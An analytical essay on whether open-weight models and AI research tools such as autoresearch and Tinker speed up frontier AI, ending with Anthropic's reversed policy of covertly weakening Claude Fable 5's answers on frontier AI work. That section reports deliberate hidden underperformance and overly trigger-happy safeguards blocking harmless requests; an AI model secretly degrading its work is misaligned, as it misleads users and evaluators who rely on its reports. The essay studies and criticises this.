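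At the frontier, computing power explained 80–90% of performance. The computing used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method were worth only a 7.5-fold increase in computing. Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold, and shared and private methods contributed about equally to that drop. This fits the spread of R1's methods, which was fastest among people making smaller and cheaper reasoning models.

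The 7.5-fold figure covers anything that made later models better on average, whether developers read about it in a paper, learned it from staff they had hired, or worked it out themselves, so it does not measure the effect of openness. The data also end two months after R1's release, and the estimates of computing power leave out reinforcement learning. Published methods may therefore matter more to the frontier now than Mertens and colleagues could detect.

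### Why developers who are behind release their models

Open models could also push leading developers to move faster, even if those developers learn nothing from them. That requires a steady supply of good open models, and it is not obvious why companies would give away models that are so expensive to build.

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, offer an explanation based on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. In their model of a research race, each developer has a position that represents its scientific progress. Opening its work improves a developer's own position, because outsiders fix bugs, suggest improvements and want to work there. It also improves the positions of its rivals, who can study and build on what it releases. Developer i ends up at

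μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

dᵢ is developer i's position if nobody opens anything, and δᵢ is what it gains by opening its own work. Δⱼᵢ is what it gains when rival j opens, and the sum runs over all its rivals. Each a is 1 for a developer that opens and 0 for one that stays closed, though a version of the model allows values in between for partial openness. The winner of the race takes everything, so developer i cares only about μᵢ minus the position of its best rival.

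Suppose the leader is at 100, the runner-up at 95 and a third developer at 80. If the third developer opens its work, it might gain 5 points while the leader gains 2, because the leader already knows most of what the release contains. The third developer's deficit shrinks from 20 points to 17, so it benefits from opening its work. If the leader opens its work, it might also gain 5 points, but the runner-up gains 8. The lead shrinks from 5 points to 2, so the leader keeps its work closed.

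The prediction roughly matches what companies have done. DeepSeek opened its models while it was behind, and OpenAI has kept its strongest models closed since GPT-3. Companies also have motives that the model leaves out. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) notes that big companies want to "commoditize their complements", which means making the things customers use alongside their products cheaper. An advertising company like Meta gains from cheap AI models even if it sells none.

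We can't learn from the model whether open release speeds up the frontier. A release moves the leader forward by whatever the leader learns from it, and Mladenovic and colleagues assume, rather than estimate from data, that this is small when the release comes from a weak developer. They also hold each developer's own progress fixed, so a leader in their model never works faster or cuts its budget because of an open rival. They leave out safety and define the best outcome for society as the one with the most scientific progress, which assumes that faster is better.

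### Do cheap open models make leaders hurry?

The clearest statement from a leader came a week after R1's release, when Altman wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor! we will pull up some releases", as The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* reports. This is direct evidence that an open model affected OpenAI's release schedule. But releasing a finished model early gives people access sooner but doesn't make the next model arrive earlier unless the company also cuts testing short or starts the next training run early, and Altman mentioned neither.

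Spending is a better guide to the pace of the frontier, because so much of its progress comes from computing power. Investors at first expected R1 to reduce spending, since AI companies would need fewer chips if good models were so cheap to train. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day. Meta nevertheless kept to its plan to invest between $60 billion and $65 billion in 2025, according to CNBC Africa. Zuckerberg said it was too early to know what R1 meant for such investment, but he still expected heavy spending to be a strategic advantage.

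A year later, Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026. According to Goldman, Meta was trying to catch Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all keep their best models closed. Meta's increased budget is good evidence that competition raises spending, but weak evidence that competition from open models such as DeepSeek's does.

Amodei described one way open release could speed up the frontier. He wrote that R1 arrived at a "crossover point" at which several companies could temporarily make good reasoning models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He expected this to end soon, as everyone moved on to larger training runs. A leading lab can escape cheap imitators by training a model they can't afford to match, and larger training runs are the main way the frontier advances. Each step of this argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of any lab's spending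 is a response to open models.

Open models do at least put pressure on the prices of closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a broad index of capability, at 60% of the price. It also reports that open models reached a given level of capability about four months after closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but it took these figures largely from independent testing groups. A company that sells a closed model therefore has only a few months before someone offers a comparable model for less. It might respond by building its next model sooner, or it might conclude that the next model will not earn back its cost.

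### Can openness reduce investment?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this possibility in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), long before open-weight models competed with commercial ones. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and freely publishing algorithms and scientific ideas, and he separated its effects by how long they would take.

He thought opening existing research would, in the short term, spread current techniques to more people. Software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. He expected the effect to be small because so much AI research was already public.

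Over a period long enough for new research to be done, openness also affects whether anyone funds it. On this point, Bostrom distinguished between a rule that makes all developers more open and one developer's decision to be more open than its rivals.

A general rule of openness would make it harder to profit from a new idea, since competitors could use it at once. Economists have long argued that temporary monopolies, though bad for customers, give companies a reason to innovate. Without monopolies, companies would still have some reasons to innovate. Copying takes time, so an inventor still gets a head start. Companies also do research so they can keep understanding other people's work, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Openness would save effort, because labs would no longer duplicate one another's secret work. Bostrom concluded that such a rule could either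 speed up progress or slow it down.

When a single lab is open, its competitors can still keep their own discoveries private, so most of their incentive to invest remains. Bostrom thought this kind of openness would plausibly speed up progress, especially in theory and in better ways of building things. He was not certain, though, and cited a 2003 growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free innovation can, under some conditions, displace so much commercial innovation that growth falls.

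On this analysis, voluntary releases such as R1 and gpt-oss are more likely to speed up AI than to slow it. But Bostrom assumed that a lab gives away research its competitors can build on. Competitors can also build on released weights, but the weights compete directly with what they sell, so a release could reduce their profits much more than a published algorithm would. Meta's investment kept rising after R1, which suggests that any resulting discouragement to invest was weaker than its other reasons to spend. Such an effect can't be ruled out, because nobody knows how much Meta would have spent without open models.

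### A law requiring open weights

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, replied the same day in *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), proposing to slow AI down by making it more open. He calls for a law requiring open weights for any AI model that a company offers to the public. Anthropic would have to publish the weights of its model Fable on the day of its release, and OpenAI would have to do the same with Astra.

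Gold distrusts the alternatives, such as rules on outside evaluators or limits on computing power. He expects the leading labs to help write them, because nobody else knows the technical details well enough. Each new requirement would then protect those labs from smaller competitors that can't afford lawyers and compliance staff. He considers his own rule too simple to game or dodge.

He does not explain how the law would slow anything down. The most likely mechanism is a loss of income. If anyone could download Fable, hosting companies that had paid nothing to train it could sell access for little more than the cost of running it. Anthropic would struggle to recover the cost of training and have less money and less reason to train a successor. The effect could be large for companies that earn most of their income by selling access to their models.

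The weak point is that Gold exempts models a company never offers to the public, along with research models, even if they are the most capable systems in existence. A lab could keep its best model to itself and use it to write software, develop drugs or carry out AI research, then sell the results. In Bostrom's example of a similar incentive, a mining company that invents a better way to extract ore profits by using it on its own deposits, even if competitors are free to copy the technique.

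Labs can already hold back a finished model, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos from general release. Gold's law would give them a strong commercial reason to do so more often. The public would then have full control of weaker models but no access to the best ones, and frontier work would continue with outsiders seeing less of it. Much would also depend on what counts as offering a model to the public, since Gold does not say whether a lab could sell a closed model to a few large companies under private contracts.

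Some developers would lose less than others. Meta can pay for AI research out of its advertising income, so the law might shift the lead from specialised labs to companies with other businesses. Whenever a lab did release a frontier model, every competitor could immediately study, fine-tune and distil it, so followers would have much better material to work with even though the leader had less money. Bostrom could not determine how this kind of general rule would affect the speed of progress.

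Extending the law to internal models would close the loophole but make the law far more dangerous. Developers would have to give every new frontier system to anyone who wanted it, possibly before they had finished testing it, and could never take it back. If internal models stayed exempt, the law would probably reduce investment by labs that depend on selling access, though nobody has estimated by how much. It would be an unreliable way to slow frontier development, and it would force the public release of frontier models that a cautious developer might prefer to offer only through its own servers.

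### Openness and the option to pause

Bostrom expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development in the long term. Any acceleration would still leave less time to prepare. Safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would help them less than it would help capabilities researchers.

Bostrom was more worried that openness would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. He saw an advantage in this, because a single small group would be less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But a close race also makes it harder to be careful. Suppose a lab has built a very advanced system and needs six more months to make it controllable. If its lead is only one month, it can't take that time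 without letting a less careful competitor overtake it. The same applies to any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag lends some support to this example. If open-weight developers kept up their pace, a leader that stopped for six months would end up behind them. According to Amodei, the leading American companies, whose best models are closed, are also rarely more than a few months apart. Open models put more developers close behind the leader, but a lab that wanted to pause would face much the same problem without them.

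## Is a tool for doing AI research different from a model?

A research tool helps people produce new AI capabilities, whereas a released model gives them one that already exists. The tool could therefore help someone advance the frontier even if nothing in it is at the frontier. It is also harder to judge before release. OpenAI could test gpt-oss and compare it with rival models, but a research tool's capabilities depend on who uses it, how much computing power they have and, increasingly, which AI model operates it.

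### How autoresearch works

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who by then worked independently, released a small program that lets an AI agent do research overnight. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, built it around three files. One prepares the training data and measures the results, and the agent must leave it alone. Another contains the code that defines and trains a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The third holds instructions in plain English, which the user writes. The user starts a coding agent such as Claude or Codex, points it to the instructions and leaves. The agent then repeats a cycle:

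1. It edits the training code. It might change the model's design, for example, or the optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.
2. It trains the model for five minutes on a single graphics processor.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data. The score is in bits per byte, the average amount of information needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.
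4. It keeps the edit if the score improved, discards it if not, and starts again.

The five-minute limit on each experiment allows about 12 an hour, or 100 in a night. It also makes different changes comparable, because a bigger model takes longer on each example and scores better only if its size makes up for training on fewer of them. But a faster processor does more training in five minutes, so people with different hardware can't compare their scores.

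Karpathy let an agent run for two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. The public *Leaderboard* for nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small chatbots cheaply, supports the 11% figure. On 9 March, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 on eight processors fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. An agent found all the improvements on a 12-layer model, and they carried over to a 24-layer one. The leaderboard does not give the number of experiments. Karpathy notes there that he used a private version of autoresearch, so people who download the public one may get different results.

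Less than a week earlier, a human contributor had achieved a larger improvement by suggesting a different training dataset, which cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The agent could not have made that change in the public version of autoresearch, because it may not edit the file that handles the data.

Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, tried autoresearch on a model for the company's internal data and reported a 19% gain in performance after 37 experiments in one night. Nobody outside Shopify can check that figure, and it measures something different from Karpathy's 11%. Early gains may also come more easily on code that experts have not tuned.

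Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a set of methods that labs have used for years to search automatically for better model designs. Those methods mostly try random variations or imitate evolution. Karpathy replied that AutoML was far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up online. Kahn makes the more important distinction that the agent is improving a different and much smaller model, not itself. It could improve itself only if its discoveries also worked on models as large as the one running it.

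### Do small-scale gains reach the frontier?

Karpathy wrote that "all LLM [large language model] frontier labs will do this." He expects labs to have many agents tune small models, then test the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. He admitted that this is much more complicated than his own experiment, in which the agent had only 630 lines of code to work with, but he called doing it "just engineering".

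The best public evidence comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds, a 31-fold improvement. The third record introduced an optimizer called Muon, which developers later used in the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. An idea from a public contest on a tiny model can therefore spread to very large ones.

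Muon was an exception, though. Fairly simple changes, such as moving to a newer software library, account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain, and a leading lab may already have made many of them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains in the history of language models came from ideas that become more valuable at larger scale. An agent will tend to miss such ideas if it discards every change that doesn't help a small model within five minutes.

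Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged that none involved a deep idea, although one agent noticed that the code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone realising. Recent human contributions looked similar, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 competed for two weeks on one version of the contest. The agents could change only the optimizer and related settings, and the aim was to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. After about 10,000 runs, the best agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. But the agents relied heavily on methods that people had published, and Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times.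 When the company required the agents to use only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

In a later trial, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. The models started from code that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record had fallen to 2,600. After 24 hours, Claude Fable 5 had closed about 41% of that gap and GPT-5.5 had closed 8%. Fable 5 reached 82% in just under nine days. No model found a fundamentally new method, and most tried similar ideas. The stronger models were better at telling a real gain from random variation, and they retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the code. Results vary a lot between runs, and Prime Intellect kept the best of several, so small differences between models mean little. The company is also not confident that methods found this way would work in full-scale training.

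Still, replacing one model with another made a fivefold difference under the same rules. A downloaded research tool therefore improves whenever a better model becomes available, even if its creator never updates it. For the same reason, a model developer can restrict what public tools do by restricting its model, as Anthropic has done by limiting AI research requests made to Claude Fable 5.

### Computing power limits what the public can do

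Trying autoresearch for eight hours would cost around $24, plus the cost of the coding agent, at the price of about $3 an hour that Karpathy gives for a processor in *nanochat*. Training a model as good as GPT-2 costs about $48. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, several million times as much.

Between those extremes, the cost rises quickly. Prime Intellect's two-week trial used about 14,000 processor-hours, which would cost at least $42,000 at Karpathy's price. A start-up or a well-funded university group could pay that, but most individuals could not. The last stage of the process Karpathy describes is testing the results on a model of frontier size, which hardly anyone outside a major lab could do.

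Autoresearch therefore does not put the public on equal terms with the labs. It turns computing power into better training methods, so it is most useful to whoever has the most computing power. But leading labs hardly needed Karpathy's release, since they could easily have written something similar. If the public version speeds up the frontier, it will probably be because many more people search for improvements and publish what they find. Someone working with one processor in their spare time might find the next method like Muon, and labs could then pay for the expensive tests.

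### What Tinker provides and what its owner controls

A fine-tuning service rents out computing power along with the tool, which reduces the problem of getting that power. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched one called Tinker in October 2025. Its stated aim, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker, an API for fine-tuning*, is to enable "more people to do research on cutting-edge models and customize them ...".

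Users write ordinary Python code and choose the training data, the order of the training steps and the formula that scores the model's errors. VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here* describes two of the basic commands. The forward_backward command runs examples through the model and calculates how its adjustable numbers should change, and sample generates the model's answers. With these, users can build their own forms of reinforcement learning, including ones like DeepSeek's.

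Thinking Machines keeps control of the hardware. It schedules the work, assigns processors and saves versions of the model, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). It saves money with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional numbers. Many customers can then share the same processors.

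Tinker began with open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba, which anyone could already download. It let more people retrain the large ones, which otherwise takes expensive hardware and the skill to run it. Safety researchers gained from this too. eWeek's *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* lists the non-profit Redwood Research among the early users, along with teams at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley.

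*Fine-Tuning Simplified* reports that people had to join a waitlist at launch. This let Thinking Machines decide whom to admit and when, but a waitlist does not in itself check what applicants plan to do. The company can also close accounts, as any hosted service can. However, someone it turns away can rent processors elsewhere and fine-tune the same open models, so vetting would do more to stop people who lack engineering skill than to stop a well-equipped group.

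Fine-tuning starts from a model that someone else has trained, which limits how capable the result can be. It can still improve a model a great deal, as reinforcement learning improved R1-Zero's mathematics. A Tinker user with good data in a narrow field might build a model that beats every general-purpose system there. This would advance the frontier in that field, even though both the tool and the original model were available to everyone.

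In July 2026 Thinking Machines released the weights of its own model, Inkling, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company described Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It recommended the model as a base for customisation and offered fine-tuning of it on Tinker from the start, so giving away the model can bring customers to the paid service. This is the strategy Lambert described, in which a company makes a complement to its own product cheaper.

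Inkling is also an example of how open models can help developers train new ones. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the final phase of its training used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Thinking Machines widened access with a model it did not claim was at the frontier, but the company was already training more powerful successors.

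### Safety tools can make models more capable

Some research tools are meant to make AI safer. For example, researchers share software libraries for *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how the calculations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Many hope this work will one day reveal whether a model is deceiving people. But understanding a model better may also help people make it more capable.

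Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* identifies three ways this could happen. A study could directly reveal a better way to build models, although Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no study that had. It could give other researchers an idea, which had already happened twice. Interpretability tools could also speed up ordinary development, since a developer who can see whether a model has learned a particular concept can correct its training sooner.

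One of the two known cases is H3, a component for language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to compare the words in a text with one another, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead keep a running memory of the text. Their computation grows little faster than the length of the text, but they were worse at language.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used interpretability research to find out why. Researchers at Anthropic had argued that transformers learn from examples in a prompt largely by finding where the same thing appeared earlier and recalling what came after it. Fu and colleagues tested this ability with short strings of symbols. When a marker appeared a second time, the model had to give the letter that followed it the first time. A small attention model was right every time, while two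 existing state space models scored 36% and 7%.

The team designed H3 to remember what followed a particular item and to compare items across a text, two abilities those models seemed to lack. H3 got every answer right. A 125-million-parameter model that combined H3 with two layers of attention predicted web text better than a transformer of similar size. The team also had promising results with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, about a sixty-fifth the size of GPT-3.

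Research into how transformers work therefore helped someone design a rival to them, but it is less clear that this affected the frontier. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum discussion of H3, Chan wrote that, as far as he knew, no advance of this kind had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, is less reassuring. It argues that close study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", if informal analysis counts as interpretability. It also encourages researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models.

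Past experience may be a poor guide. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it was not yet good enough to be much use to anyone. They expected better tools to help both safety and capabilities more. They also expected a few discoveries to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published several minor results without harm can't assume that a major one will be safe to publish.

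They advised sharing the work with the most potential to improve capabilities with only a few trusted people at first, and publishing low-risk work widely. A basic discovery about how neural networks learn would call for caution, but a new example of a known mechanism would not. Some of the researchers they consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, opposed secrecy because he wanted a large field that included academics and thought indirect effects on capabilities were too hard to predict. Nate Soares would have preferred a large community that shared its findings only among its members and promised not to use them to improve capabilities.

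The advice is easier to follow for a paper than for a software library. An author can send a paper to ten people, but a library is valuable largely because many people use, check and improve it. Leading labs can also use a public library on their unreleased models, while outsiders can use it only on models whose weights they have. The labs could use that advantage to make their models safer, more capable or both.

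### Clune's case for self-improving AI

Some researchers openly want to build tools that improve AI without human help. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence to do this. He takes the danger seriously, and contributed, with many other researchers, to Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). An intelligence explosion happens when AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, faster each time.

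In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune gives three reasons. He believes superintelligent AI could cure all diseases, create abundance and protect the environment, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He also thinks people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should help to build it well. Finally, he argues the same methods can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have used related techniques to find prompts that make models misbehave and to discover unexpected abilities in a model.

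The argument that someone will inevitably build self-improving AI doesn't settle when it should arrive. A new company brings more money and staff to the effort and may make it happen sooner, leaving less time to solve the safety problems Clune worries about. Rival companies can all defend themselves with the same argument, and their competition then makes the outcome look more inevitable than it was. Clune could answer that one company will hardly change the date but might change how carefully the work is done. That is plausible if his company develops safety methods that its rivals adopt. He promises to prioritize safety but doesn't say what evidence would make the company stop.

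His other two arguments do not remove this difficulty. If AI is delayed, people will die of diseases it might have cured, but waiting could still be worthwhile if it made a disaster much less likely. The safety techniques he cites are a good reason to keep developing such techniques. But he and others created them before founding the company, which suggests that safety researchers can make progress on them without first building a self-improving system.

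### Will labs share their best research tools?

Many of the people building AI share Clune's worry. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, researchers said it made other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it.

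The researchers disagreed about how close AI was to automating their own work. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen researchers distinguished between running experiments and having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Prime Intellect's later trials fit that expectation fairly well. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews.

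Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to be interviewed, and the team recruited some of them because they had published on the subject, so the group may be more concerned than AI researchers in general. The interviews also took place before autoresearch and the models in Prime Intellect's trials existed.

The researchers also asked whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems for themselves. The detailed results are less lopsided. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought release would depend on the company or on government action.

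The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a public release would help competitors. Another was the shortage of computing power, since a processor that serves customers can't run a lab's own experiments at the same time. Selling a research model to the public could therefore slow the lab's own research. But sales also bring in money for more processors, and the need for revenue was the most common reason for expecting public release.

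If the best research models stay inside the labs, free tools such as autoresearch will still be useful, but people will have to run them with weaker models and far less computing power. Outsiders would also know less about how fast AI was improving. The researchers were split on whether governments should set red lines, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them. One objection was that a limit precise enough to enforce, such as a test score, may not match the danger it is meant to prevent. Several preferred requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research, so that outsiders would know what the labs' private tools could do without everyone having access to them.

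## Should a lab limit outsiders' use of its models for AI research?

A lab can let everyone use a model and still limit what they can do with it in AI research. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and at first did not tell users when the limits applied to them. The protest that followed mixed three questions: whether to limit this use at all, whether to hide the limits, and whether a company should set limits for possible competitors.

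### What Anthropic limited

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. To release Fable 5 to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for risky requests. When a request concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Fable still answered requests to help develop frontier language models, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful and gave the user no sign of this. The original policy, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), gave three examples of the work it covered: building the systems for a model's initial training, building the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic could weaken an answer by changing the user's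 prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it responded, or fine-tuning a small part of the model.

The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But very few organisations do frontier work, so a limit that affects almost no traffic could still affect most of Anthropic's customers who build large models.

Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, describes two related worries. One is that AI as a whole will advance faster, though Anthropic called the severity of this risk uncertain. The other is that Claude will help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company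 argued that technical limits were also needed, because otherwise the developers most willing to break the terms would gain the most.

### The reversal

Critics found the policy within hours, and they included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that labs had hyped AI safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, said that concentrating these capabilities would slow science.

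On 10 June Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company revised the system card the next day. Now, when a request hits the limits, users of Anthropic's apps get an answer from the latest Opus model and a notice naming that model. Developers who use Fable through the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set another model to answer instead.

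The system card disclosed the original restriction from the start, including that users would not see it, and specified that Fable would not hand the affected requests to another model. Some press accounts got this wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model's documentation did not disclose the restriction and that Fable quietly passed the requests to a weaker model.

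The disclosure was easy to miss, though, in a 319-page card. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert quotes a passage from the launch announcement that listed only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever Opus took over. A customer who read only that passage would reasonably have assumed that Fable had no hidden limits.

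Anthropic kept the limit and warned that its classifiers might block more harmless requests. Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the model's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Such safeguards can become more precise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust.

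Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names cybersecurity and biology as the areas where Fable has strong safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply to use Mythos instead. It is unclear whether the limit on frontier AI development still applies to Fable 5.2, or whether OpenAI or Google has a comparable limit.

### Why hiding the limit was a mistake

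Secretly giving mediocre answers does have a practical advantage over refusing, because the user may never realise that anything is wrong. Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request, break it into innocent-looking pieces or switch to another company's model.

But honest users can't tell when an answer has been weakened either. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to make a training program faster, and the new version turns out slower. The idea may have been bad, the model may not have been good enough, or Anthropic may have weakened the answer. The researcher could end up abandoning a good idea. Although the limit affected only 0.03% of traffic, nobody could know which 0.03%, so anyone who used Fable for machine learning had some reason to distrust it.

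A hidden limit can also damage safety work. An outside evaluator testing how well Fable does AI research might mistake deliberate weakening for a lack of ability and underestimate how close the model was to automating that research.

Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to impose its visible limits on biology and cybersecurity, and asked why it had not used a classifier for AI research too. Anthropic then began using one. Lambert welcomed the change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

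People who support the limit can accept all of this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to want anyone else developing frontier models with Fable, even if some of those reasons are commercial. He still calls the original policy a serious mistake. A visible limit withholds the same help. Its main disadvantage is that it is easier to get around, but this is minor compared with the benefit of letting every other user trust the answers.

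### How much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic

The safety argument for limiting this use depends on models speeding up AI research substantially. In June, Anthropic's own evidence of this was mixed. According to the system card, Mythos 5 did not seem close to being able to replace the company's researchers, and Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling of its rate of progress because of AI. A smaller speed-up could still have been a concern, but the card did not show that Fable would transform a competitor's research.

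METR published stronger evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

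The main measurement used an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the company's training compute had not caused this. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

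METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, instead of 1.9 times. Both the 80% and the 1.9 are uncertain, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that access to a strong model can matter a great deal to a large lab.

Anthropic's employees believe the effect on their own work is much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. Even if it is accurate, progress might be only twice as fast. If half of a project's time is human work and half is waiting for experiments to run, doing the human work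 12 times as fast would still leave the project taking more than half as long as before.

METR's findings make Anthropic's worry about accelerating other developers more plausible than it was in June. But METR measured what happens when a lab with thousands of specialised chips and its own unreleased models uses AI throughout its research, not what a customer could achieve with Fable.

### Whom the limit slows down

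A limit on outsiders slows progress at the frontier only if some of them are close enough to advance it. OpenAI and Google are, but they can use their own models, including any they have not released. Anthropic's head of product said Fable scored 10 to 20 points higher than other frontier models, so a rival might have gained something from using it. The gain would have been smaller than METR's figures suggest, because METR compared Anthropic's current progress with a time when AI helped much less, while a rival would be switching from a strong model to a somewhat better one.

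Most university researchers and small start-ups might benefit a great deal from Fable's help, but they can't pay for a frontier training run. Blocking them would deprive them of knowledge without doing much to slow frontier AI development. Anthropic says the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, and the good results Prime Intellect got from Fable 5 on its small-model contest suggest that work at that scale was still possible.

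The limit probably matters most to a company that can afford a large training run but has no model as good as Fable. Fable could help such a company catch up sooner, and the company might then push the frontier forward itself. But Anthropic was withholding only Fable's advantage over Opus 4.8, an older model that still answered in Anthropic's apps. The company trying to catch up could also use open-weight models.

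Anthropic continued to use its own models without this limit. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, called the policy "the opposite of the safe path". He argued that the leading lab was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. As a result, he argued, the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

METR's assessment supports the factual part of his argument. According to The Indian Express, the speed-up came from internal models that outsiders could not use. If Anthropic's main concern is the overall pace of AI, it could slow that pace much more by restricting its own research than by restricting its customers'.

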